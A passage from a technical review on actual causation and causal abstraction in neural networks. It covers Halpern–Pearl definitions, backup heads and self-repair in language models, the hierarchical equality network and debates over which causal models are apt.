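A contributing cause is close to a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, and a path-changing cause is close to a cause under the modified one. But Fischer rejects Halpern's treatment of overdetermination, which counts the two overdetermining factors together as the cause.

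Fischer keeps all three concepts mainly for a practical reason. Acting on a total cause is enough to prevent the effect. With a path-changing cause, we also have to stop the backup from responding, and with contributing causes, we have to act on each one separately. This seems a good reason to use all three concepts for neural networks, because someone who wants to stop a model from giving an answer needs to know which kind of cause they are dealing with.

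### The same equations with different intuitions

Choosing a definition leaves some questions open, because people can make opposite judgements about two cases with the same equations. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equation is that the victim survives if there is an antidote or there is no poison. This is the same as the redundant network's equation, with "antidote present" for A and "poison absent" for B. When two bullets hit a victim simultaneously, people readily call both causes of the death, but most deny that the antidote caused the survival. On the original definition, the antidote is a cause. On the modified definition, it is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison, which Halpern thinks is not so unreasonable.

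The philosopher Ned Hall describes a case that parallels the backup network. An engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have on the left-hand track. In a slightly simplified version, let A be 1 if the engineer flips the switch, B be 1 if the train takes the left-hand track, and Y be 1 if it arrives. Then B = 1 − A and Y = max(A, B), the same equations as for the backup network. If we hold B at 0, the flip counts as a cause of the arrival, though it seems only to have changed the route.

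Halpern rules out scenarios that are less normal than what actually happened. A train that fails to go left when the switch points left is abnormal, so we should ignore that scenario, and the flip no longer counts as a cause. But the same rule could stop us from calling A a cause in the backup network. To show that A caused the yes, we held B at 0 while A was 0, a combination the network never produces on any input. The structural equations give no reason to allow this scenario while excluding the one with the train. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations.

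### Backup heads and self-repair

Language models contain components that behave much like the backup network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John. "Name mover" heads write the recipient's name to the output. Other heads, the "backup name movers", don't normally do this but take over when researchers knock out the name movers.

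McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured a component's importance by its total and direct effects, which correspond to total and direct causes. The total effect of altering a component includes the responses of everything downstream, which the direct effect leaves out. In the backup network, ablating A has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −1.

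McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time while Chinchilla completed 1,209 factual statements. When they did this, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. Some late MLP layers, which normally suppress the model's leading candidate for the next word, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers who described the GPT-2 small circuit had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so it can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggested using Halpern's framework to decide whether the original layer or its replacement is responsible for an output.

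Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that ablation does not remove. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

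Normalisation, which rescales the model's activations by their overall size, may have caused 30% of this repair. Suppose the correct word's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Ablating the head makes the activations slightly smaller, so normalisation scales everything up by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a fall of only 0.21, even if no later head or neuron has changed what it writes. In pre-emption as philosophers describe it, a second cause would produce the effect if the first were absent, but here there is no second cause.

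### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

More recent work has measured how strong the backups are and questioned whether they are dormant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 small changed the model's margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

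They also proved that a backup may be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the undisturbed model. For example, we can add a component N, which always writes 0 and feeds into nothing, to the backup network. On the original input, B and N are both 0, and neither slightly changing nor ablating either one affects the answer. They differ only after we remove A, when the answer depends on B but still not on N.

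Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the undisturbed model reached 67%. When they instead removed other trios of heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing.

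In a further experiment, they removed the name movers and kept the outputs of the heads their method had identified at their original values. The margin then fell sharply. This is close to applying Halpern's second condition to a language model, because it changes the candidate cause and holds some other variables at their actual values. The result supports treating the name movers as a joint cause of the answer, although the margin can fall without the answer changing.

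Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a backup switching on is really an opponent letting go. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons along a scale. At 1 the signal was normal, at −1 it had the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 it was halfway between. A dormant backup should contribute nothing new until the signal falls far enough, and then switch on. A component that always responds in proportion to the core signal should follow a straight line instead:

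contribution = baseline + slope × signal

Of 81 downstream components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. One neuron in Gemma lowered the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 when the model was undisturbed, and raised it by 3.9 after the researchers weakened and reversed the core signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted contributions at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

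A counterweight needs a different causal explanation from a backup. Suppose A writes 1, a counterweight R writes the negative of A's output, the rest of the network contributes 0.5, and the model answers yes if the total is above zero. The total is 0.5 with or without A. If we ablate A but hold R at −1, the total drops to −0.5 and the model answers no, so A is a cause of the yes on the modified definition, even though A only cancelled the −1 that it caused R to write.

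Halpern also discusses a case like this, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee and the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. On all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable and again appeals to normality. So the modified definition treats A the same way whether the component that compensates for it is a backup or a counterweight, although it seems right to credit A with the output only when that component is a backup.

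It is still unclear how many backups are counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues studied the four larger models on a single task and chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Their figure of 52 out of 81 is therefore not a general rate. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit the pattern. The ranking by Gong and colleagues doesn't resolve this either, because it measures how much the size of a head's effect grows, and a head that moved from weak opposition to strong support would also score highly.

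### What single ablations miss

Mueller connects these findings to pre-emption and claims that simple ablation would find the active component but miss the backup. But under the backup network's equations, ablating A has a total effect of exactly zero when compensation is complete, so simple ablation misses both components. Measuring A's direct effect would reveal it, but that requires holding B fixed. The same result follows from Mueller's own description of pre-emption, in which stopping Suzy's throw would not save the bottle.

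The claim holds for partial compensation, which is what researchers have mostly found. With 70% repair, ablating a component whose direct effect is 1 still lowers the logit by 0.3. A researcher would find the component but badly underestimate its direct effect. Mueller recommends ablating the components already found and then looking for new ones, and the method of Gong and colleagues does this systematically. But this approach needs an already identified component to start from, and single ablations don't reveal one when the repair is complete.

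Overdetermination is harder to search for because researchers may not know of any component to start from. Mueller suggests adding activations as well as removing them. If both components in the redundant network write 0 and the model answers no, setting A to 1 changes the answer to yes. This shows that A can be sufficient for a yes. Ablating any single component on the original input would not reveal this.

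Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so each one's effect can be measured. Even in the redundant network, ablating A lowers the sum from 2 to 1 without changing the answer, so recording the sum reveals A's effect. In the backup network, ablating A changes neither the sum nor the answer, so recording the sum doesn't help.

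### Why a chain of dependences can fail to connect its ends

Lewis allowed C to cause E through a chain of events, each depending on the one before, even if E does not depend directly on C. In a well-known counterexample, also from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. If such a chain were enough for causation, the boulder would have caused the hiker's survival, even though the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

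Mueller reports that when B depends on A and C depends on B, C also depends on A if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Single neurons rarely meet either condition, because many other neurons also influence B, and A can usually affect C through other paths. A layer's entire output may be a suitable bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret. So in a circuit diagram, an arrow from A to B and another from B to the output don't establish that the output depends on A.

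This creates a dilemma for anyone who draws such diagrams. Mueller illustrates it with Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues the list "1, 2, 3" with "4". Marks and colleagues had traced a circuit for this behaviour that included a layer-3 feature for "next number", but nothing in the circuit fed into that feature. Mueller reran their method to explain the feature's activation instead of the model's answer. The new circuit ran from detectors for particular numbers, through detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences.

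Unlike the original, the new circuit shows how the model builds the feature. It also contains features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. Keeping every local dependence would soon make a circuit unreadable, but keeping only what affects the final answer hides how the model arrives at it. This is a single case with hand-labelled features, but choosing between the two circuits means choosing which effect to explain, and each circuit can be correct for its own effect.

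### The cost of finding every cause

To apply Halpern's definition exhaustively, we must consider three roles for each component. It can belong to the candidate cause, stay fixed at its actual value, or respond as usual. Even if each component has only one alternative value, n components give 3ⁿ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is at least as hard for sets of variables, because we must also check that no smaller set would do.

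Exact answers are still possible for small models. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the minimal causes of a network's prediction without testing every combination. The algorithm picks a candidate cause and groups many choices of which other variables to hold fixed. It calculates limits on the network's output for the whole group. If the prediction can't change anywhere within those limits, the algorithm discards the group. If the prediction must change everywhere within them, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and repeats the calculation for each half.

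This worked for models with up to 28 variables, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, with a limit of three minutes per case. The variables were yes-or-no input features, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, rather than the network's internal components.

Reyd and colleagues give up the guarantee of completeness to get polynomial running time. Their basic algorithm keeps a shortlist of promising interventions and extends them step by step. It needs a way to check whether an intervention removes the outcome, and a score for how close it came. Researchers could get both from a language model by rerunning it with components ablated and using the logit margin as the score. They would still have to restrict each component to a short list of possible values, because the algorithm doesn't handle continuous ones.

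Even an exact search often finds more than one minimal cause for an output. In experiments by Strobel and colleagues, this happened in 68.7% of cases. The model, the input and the definition of a cause together determine the full list of minimal causes, but in those cases they don't single out one as the cause.

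## Causal abstraction: when a simpler causal description is true of a network

Besides citing parts of a network, such as heads, neurons and layers, researchers also explain its answers by naming the steps of an algorithm. For example, they might say that a network answered "not alike" because the second pair did not match, although no variable in the network's equations stands for "the second pair matches". This kind of explanation is true only if a relation called causal abstraction holds between the network and a simpler causal model. Roughly, matching interventions on the two models must have matching results.

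### Two routes to the same result

The modern theory starts with *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), in which Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformation, a relation that holds between two causal models when they describe the same system consistently. One model might leave out some of the other's variables, replace many small quantities with their average, or replace a process with the equilibrium it settles into.

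Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. An exact transformation needs two maps. The first, τ, takes the values of all of L's variables and returns values for H's variables. The second, ω, takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. For models without randomness, Geiger, Harding and Icard state the condition as follows:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on L, L_i is the model L after that intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simpler model, and run that model. The two sides must give the same values for every intervention that ω covers.

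The definition leaves the choice of ω almost free, and *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that it can therefore relate two models whose causal relations conflict. In one model, a background condition sets X₁, and X₂ copies X₁. In the other, separate background conditions set X₁ and X₂, so neither affects the other. Suppose we may intervene on the first model only by setting X₁, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. If we pair "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", both models end with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1, and the same works for 0. Each model is therefore an exact transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

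Beckers and Halpern's remedy was to let τ determine ω. An intervention on the detailed model then has a high-level counterpart only if it fixes the corresponding high-level values and nothing else at that level. In their example of an election, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the simpler model records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to an intervention on the simpler model because it fixes the group's total, but setting one person's vote has no counterpart because it doesn't fix any total. They also required τ to reach every combination of high-level values, because otherwise the simpler model could contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

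### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is the strictest relation that Beckers and Halpern define, and the one they expected to come up most often in practice. Each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables, and a map converts the group's values into values of the high-level variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if these groups and maps together satisfy the exact-transformation condition.

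Geiger and colleagues proved that any such choice of groups and maps breaks down into three operations. The first removes variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. The second merges several variables into one, whose value is the list of their values. The third merges several values of a variable into one.

Merging values of a variable is safe only if they have the same effects. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) gives the example of replacing aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 milligrams with a single value, "took aspirin". This works if, for each person, all four doses would have the same outcome. If 300 milligrams would not cure someone's headache but 600 would, the question "Would aspirin cure this headache?" has no single answer, and no model with the merged variable is a constructive abstraction.

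Whether the merge passes also depends on which interventions we include. To adapt another of their examples, suppose a patient took the low dose and still has a headache. Our detailed model specifies that setting the dose to high would have cured it, but doesn't specify what setting the dose to low would do. The merged model then meets the formal definition, but it absurdly implies that the patient, who took aspirin and has a headache, would have had no headache if we had made them take aspirin. Adding the intervention that sets the dose to low rules the merged model out. With a neural network, a researcher can always run the missing intervention, so a problem like this arises only if someone leaves interventions out.

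### The equality task, worked in full

The standard example is the earlier task of deciding whether two pairs are alike (both match or neither does), called the hierarchical equality task. Psychologists have given versions of it to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons.

A circuit of three "same?" gates solves it. The inputs A₁ to A₄ are each 0 or 1. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 otherwise. B₁ is the output for A₁ and A₂, B₂ is the output for A₃ and A₄, and C is the output for B₁ and B₂. C = 1 means "alike".

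The detailed model is the thirteen-variable network that served earlier to illustrate levels of description. Three matrices hold its weights:

```
W₁ =   1  −1   0   0     W₂ =   1  −1   1   0     W₃ =     1
      −1   1   0   0            1  −1   1   0              1
       0   0   1  −1           −1   1   0   1          −0.99
       0   0  −1   1           −1   1   0   1          −0.99
```

Each column holds the weights going into one unit of the next layer. Every unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative total with zero. As before, p is the sum of the first pair of units in the first hidden layer, and q is the sum of the second pair. The output is |p − q| − 0.99(p + q), or zero if that is negative, and an output of zero means "alike".

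Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two entries of W₃ as 0.99, but these entries must be negative. With +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer "not alike". If the inputs were only 0s and 1s, the network would not need these two weights, since |p − q| already gives the right answer. It needs them when other numbers represent the items, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts. If p = 2 and q = 1, the subtraction takes the total from 1 to −1.97, and the network still answers "alike".

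To align the circuit with the network, we match each A to one input. We match B₁ to the first two units of the first hidden layer, so that B₁ is 1 if those units are equal and 0 if not. We match B₂ to the other two units in the same way. We match C to the output, so that C is 1 if the output is zero. The second hidden layer belongs to no group, so we drop it.

Now run both models on (1, 0, 1, 1), with and without interchange interventions:

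| Intervention on the network | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | B₁, B₂ in the circuit | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| First pair of units as on (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Second pair of units as on (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |

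In the second row, the first two items of the other input are equal, so both hidden units in the first pair get the value 0. The network's output falls to 0, which translates to C = 1. By the other route, the intervention translates to "set B₁ to 1". Since B₂ is already 1, the circuit also gives C = 1.

The models always agree, and we can show this without trying every combination. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, a pair of hidden units can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so p = 1 − B₁ and q = 1 − B₂. Everything later in the network depends only on p and q, and the output is zero exactly when they are equal. This argument covers all 16 inputs, with each pair of units either left alone or set to any of its three possible patterns. Geiger and colleagues built a larger version with three shapes in place of 0 and 1, and checked by computer that the models agree. When both pairs receive values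 from other inputs, there are 531,441 ways to choose the three inputs involved.

The circuit and the network can disagree when hidden units are set to values that no input produces. If we set the first two hidden units to 5 each, they are equal, so the circuit's B₁ should be 1, and on (1, 0, 1, 1) the circuit outputs "alike". But p is now 10 and the network outputs 0.1, which means "not alike". Geiger and colleagues avoid this by leaving the maps for intermediate variables undefined for such values. The circuit is therefore true of the network under interchange interventions, but not under every setting of the same units.

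### A model that is right on every input can still fail

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  
y₃ = x₁ + x₂  
z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

On the input (5, 3), the hidden units are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. We can simplify the network by first dropping y₃, so that z takes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. Then we merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. Finally, we merge that variable's values into two, "yes" if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and "no" otherwise. The resulting model outputs x₁ if the variable is "yes" and x₂ if it is "no".

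This model gives the right answer on every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction, but the last step fails their own condition. If the network runs on (5, 3) with y₁ and y₂ set to 0 and 3, their values on (1, 4), it outputs ½(0 + 3 + 8) = 5.5. The matching intervention on the simple model changes "yes" to "no", which makes the output 3.

The maximum network adds half the gap between its inputs to half their sum, rather than choosing one of the inputs. Its output therefore depends on the size of the gap, which the last merge discards. In the equality network, merging (1, 0) with (0, 1) loses nothing the later units use, because they use only the sum of the two numbers. The model of the maximum network from before the last merge, which still has the merged pair of numbers, is a constructive abstraction. The yes-or-no model describes only how the network behaves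 when nobody intervenes on its hidden units.

### Changing the variables before grouping them

Constructive abstraction assigns whole units to high-level variables. This is often impossible in trained networks, because one unit usually helps encode several things. The theory therefore lets researchers first describe the activations in new coordinates, using a function called an alignment map, or translation. The function must be invertible so that no information is lost. In the earlier example, the rotation that straightens the axes tilted by 20 degrees is a translation.

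Translations can also be much less intuitive than a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the equality task, M*, with the same inputs as the first circuit but different intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and one function computes it directly from all four inputs. C copies D₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, and no other variable depends on D₁.

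Even so, M* translates into the circuit with three gates. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ and D₂ are the same and 0 otherwise. On (1, 0, 1, 1), D₁ and D₂ are both 0, so B₂ is 1, which is correct because the second pair matches. The map is invertible because D₁ is B₁, and D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are the same.

To reproduce in M* the effect of setting B₁ to 1, we set D₁ to 1 and replace the function for D₂ with one that checks only whether A₃ and A₄ are the same. Setting D₁ alone isn't enough, because no other variable depends on it. On (1, 0, 1, 1), M* would still output "not alike", while the three-gate circuit would switch to "alike". Replacing the function for D₂ as well makes both D₂ and C equal 1 on this input. To reproduce the effect of setting B₁ to 0, we set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ check whether A₃ and A₄ differ. Either way, setting one variable in the three-gate circuit corresponds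 to replacing two functions in M*.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of operation an interventional. It takes the functions currently in the model and returns new ones, so its result can depend on earlier interventions. A set of interventionals must behave like ordinary settings of variables in two ways. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. "Flip this variable" fails the second test, because flipping twice restores the original value. "Fix this digit of a number" passes both. If a variable holds 482, changing the tens digit to 0 and the units digit to 7 gives 407 in either order. So we can treat the digits as separate variables, even though the model stores only one number. The interventionals that come from a translation always pass both tests.

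D₁ and B₁ have the same value on every input when nobody intervenes, but B₁ affects the answer in the three-gate circuit, while D₁ has no effect on the answer in M*. Both can be true because the two interventions hold different variables fixed. Setting B₁ leaves B₂ unchanged, whereas setting D₁ leaves D₂ unchanged, which in the three-gate circuit means changing B₁ and B₂ together, and their effects on C cancel. So "whether the first pair matches is a cause of the answer" has no definite truth value until we specify the other variables in the causal model.

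### Abstraction under translation

Abstraction-under-translation combines the two steps. It is defined relative to a class of permitted alignment maps, such as all rotations or all invertible linear maps. A model H is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if some map in the class turns the network into a model that has H as a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it means for a system to implement an algorithm.

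Earlier researchers reportedly trained a network on the equality task and could not find the three-gate circuit by matching its gates to groups of neurons. They found it by rotating the activations of a hidden layer. To find the rotation, they used distributed alignment search, which learns an alignment map by gradient descent. Whether we say that this network runs the circuit may therefore depend on whether we allow rotations.

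Researchers disagree about how large the class of maps should be. Most who study language models assume that linear maps are enough, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a nonlinear map. Geiger and colleagues worry that building this assumption into the theory could rule out real structure. They cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of an activation encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position, so no linear map separates the two.

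Allowing a larger class of maps makes the relation easier to satisfy. The map that turns M* into the three-gate circuit isn't linear, so a class of only linear maps excludes it. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network implements every algorithm for the task it solves if all invertible maps are allowed. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete without the class of allowed maps.

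### One network, many true abstractions

If a simpler model is a causal abstraction of a network, we can run the simpler model to find out what the network would do under every intervention that the maps cover. For example, we can work out from the circuit that changing either B₁ or B₂ would reverse the equality network's answer, and then reverse it by changing the corresponding units.

But a network can have many abstractions. We could drop B₂ from the three-gate circuit and compute C from B₁, A₃ and A₄, or drop both middle variables and compute the answer directly from the inputs. Both results are constructive abstractions of the same network. Geiger and colleagues do something similar with bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are out of order. Dropping the individual comparisons leaves a model of the list after each pass. Merging the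 passes and keeping only the final item in each position leaves a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one.

These models don't contradict one another, and the definition doesn't rank them. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model", and acknowledged that they had no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, also report no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They add a stricter notion, which requires the two models to match in the results of interventions and each function in the simpler model to correspond to an arrangement of functions in the detailed one.

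### Abstractions that are only approximately true

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and a model of a real network will usually fail somewhere. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define degrees of abstraction. In one of their examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simpler one adds only multiples of ten. Rounding down to the nearest ten translates the detailed model's numbers into the simpler model's. The detailed model adds 17 and 25 to get 42, which translates to 40, but the simpler model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

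The worst-case error is 10, and a different mix of numbers would give a different average. To say how closely an abstraction matches the network, we have to choose an error measure, a weight for each intervention, and a way to combine the results. One such choice is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the simpler model's prediction.

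Approximation also affects whether we can say that a network made a mistake partway through. Suppose a network matches the three-gate circuit except that it treats (0, 1) as a match when it is the second pair. The circuit is not an exact abstraction of this network, but if we accept it as an approximate one, we can say, as seems natural, that the network runs the circuit and sometimes gets the second step wrong. The exact abstraction has a different second gate, which outputs 1 if the items are the same or if they are 0 followed by 1, and the network always computes that gate correctly.

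Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the exact abstraction is the one the network implements, but think the simpler circuit might still explain more. For example, it might better predict the network's behaviour in new cases, or a larger system might correct the odd answers as errors. These are reasons to prefer a slightly false abstraction to a true one, but they don't come from the abstraction relation itself.

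## How the verdict on one output changes with the variables in the model

A simpler model can match a network on the result of every intervention the model covers and still lead to a different conclusion about what caused a particular output. The backup network, with equations B = 1 − A and Y = max(A, B), is a small example. On the original input, A = 1, B = 0 and Y = 1, so the output is yes.

### Four descriptions of the backup network

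Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, A = 1 is a cause of the "yes" output, because Y drops to 0 if we set A to 0 and hold B at its actual value.

If we leave B out and connect A directly to Y, then Y = max(A, 1 − A), which is 1 whether A is 0 or 1. This smaller model has no other variable to hold fixed, so in it A is not a cause. The model is still accurate about what happens when we change A, because setting A to 0 in the full network also leaves Y at 1.

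We could instead merge A and B into one variable whose value is the pair (A, B). Its actual value is (1, 0), and setting it to (0, 0) changes the output to no, so the pair is a cause. In the original model, A and B together did not count as a cause because A alone was enough. The verdict on the pair also depends on which values it can take. The network only produces (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Y is 1 for both, so ablating the pair to zero would show that it is a cause, but no interchange intervention would.

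| Variables | Equation for Y | Verdict on the original input |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and Y | max(A, B) | A is a cause |
| A and Y | 1 | A is not a cause |
| The pair (A, B), with all four values, and Y | the larger member of the pair | The pair is a cause |
| The pair (A, B), with the two values that occur, and Y | 1 | The pair is not a cause |

The model without B is an exact abstraction only if we exclude interventions on B. Under the definition that Beckers and Halpern prefer, setting B to 0 translates into doing nothing, since the smaller model has no B. On an input where A is 0, setting B to 0 changes the full network's answer from yes to no, but doing nothing leaves the smaller model's answer at yes. In practice, researchers often accept excluding interventions on omitted variables. For example, the three-gate circuit for the equality task omits the network's second hidden layer, although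 changing that layer would change the output. But the verdict that A is a cause came from setting A and B to 0 together, which is one of the excluded interventions.

A reversal can also happen under the strictest definition. Suppose A reaches the output through a relay, D, which copies it:

B = 1 − A  
D = A  
Y = max(B, D)

On the original input, B = 0, D = 1 and Y = 1. If we set A to 0 and hold B at 0, then D and Y are both 0, so A is a cause. If we merge B and D into one variable P, whose value is the pair (B, D), A is no longer a cause. Setting A to 0 changes P from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and Y stays at 1. Holding P at (0, 1) while A is 0 also keeps Y at 1.

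This time we have dropped nothing. P can take all four values, and the two models agree whenever we set A, P or Y, alone or together. The merged model is a constructive abstraction even by Beckers and Halpern's standard. It still reverses the verdict, because we can no longer hold B fixed while D responds. So an exact abstraction can change the actual causes even though it preserves the results of the interventions it translates.

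*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a model correctly predicts the effects of interventions but an abstraction of it does not. Whether a model's predictions are correct depends on which real actions count as interventions on its variables, and the abstraction relation doesn't determine that. In a neural network, it is usually clear what counts as an intervention on a single activation, which an experimenter can overwrite, but less clear for a variable that summarises many activations.

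### How often a verdict can reverse

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) proves that, under the 2005 version of the definition, a verdict can keep reversing without end as variables are added to the model. The bodyguard's unneeded antidote is an example. In a model with only the antidote and the victim's survival, the antidote is not a cause of survival. Adding a potential assassin who decided against using poison makes it a cause, because it would have mattered if the assassin had acted. If the model also includes a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, which it didn't, the antidote is no longer a cause. Adding a second potential assassin makes it a cause again, and so on. Each new model keeps all the relations between the existing variables.

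Halpern calls this "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters in practice, because the added variables make a difference only in abnormal circumstances. He proved that adding variables can't turn a single variable from a non-cause into a cause if we treat it as abnormal for a new variable to take a value other than the one its equation gives, and ignore scenarios less normal than what happened.

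This stabilises the verdict on the backup network, but most people would reject that verdict. The scenario that makes A a cause breaks B's equation, so if we ignore that scenario, A still doesn't count as a cause even after we add B.

Variables are harder to add to a model of a network than to a model of a story. In Halpern's example, the verdict alternates endlessly as potential assassins are added. In a network, any new variable has to be a quantity computed from the activations, with an equation that gives the right results. This prevents the endless alternation, but B is a real component, and adding it still reverses the verdict once. Halpern reports that Eberhardt (2014) found that, under Woodward's definition of a cause, adding variables can also reverse general causal claims, not just verdicts on single outputs.

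### Which models are apt

One reply is that only some accurate models are suitable, or "apt", for judging what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective. That choice still has to be defended. For example, a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to justify the model behind that claim, and the other side can challenge it.

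They use the example of Suzy and Billy to illustrate what a good defence involves. To argue that Suzy's throw was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on whose rock broke the bottle, such as whether Billy's rock hit the intact bottle. By this guideline, we shouldn't drop B from the backup network, because B would have been 1 if the backup had produced the "yes".

Halpern and Hitchcock also consider replacing "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" with a single variable, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. Suzy's throw then stops being a cause. They object that the two values don't exclude each other, since both rocks could hit. This objection doesn't apply to P, because its four values exclude one another. P also has different values depending on whether A or the backup produced the yes. P satisfies both guidelines, yet merging B and D into it still reverses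 the verdict on A.

They also suggest, as an intuition, that adding variables should not affect verdicts unless it changes the pattern of paths in the model. The relay network is a counterexample. If the model includes D but not B, then Y = max(1 − A, D). A has two paths to Y, one direct and one through D, and is not a cause. Adding B only puts an intermediate step on the direct path, but it makes A a cause.

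Accuracy is a more formal test of aptness. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, defines an accurate model as one that has suitable variables, assigns them their actual starting values and implies only true counterfactuals. The model without B is also accurate, because it correctly implies that Y would still have been 1 had A been 0. We therefore need a rule for combining the two models' verdicts. McDonald reports that most theories count something as a cause if at least one apt model does, whereas Hall requires every apt model to agree. A is a cause of the yes under the majority's rule but not under Hall's.

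The majority's rule can admit too many causes. McDonald describes a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things and lives at a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. It sees a scarlet chip and pecks. A model with the values "red" and "not red" is accurate if we hold the factory's production fixed, so under the rule, the chip's being red caused the peck. But if the chip could have been any colour, the model is inaccurate, because the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip.

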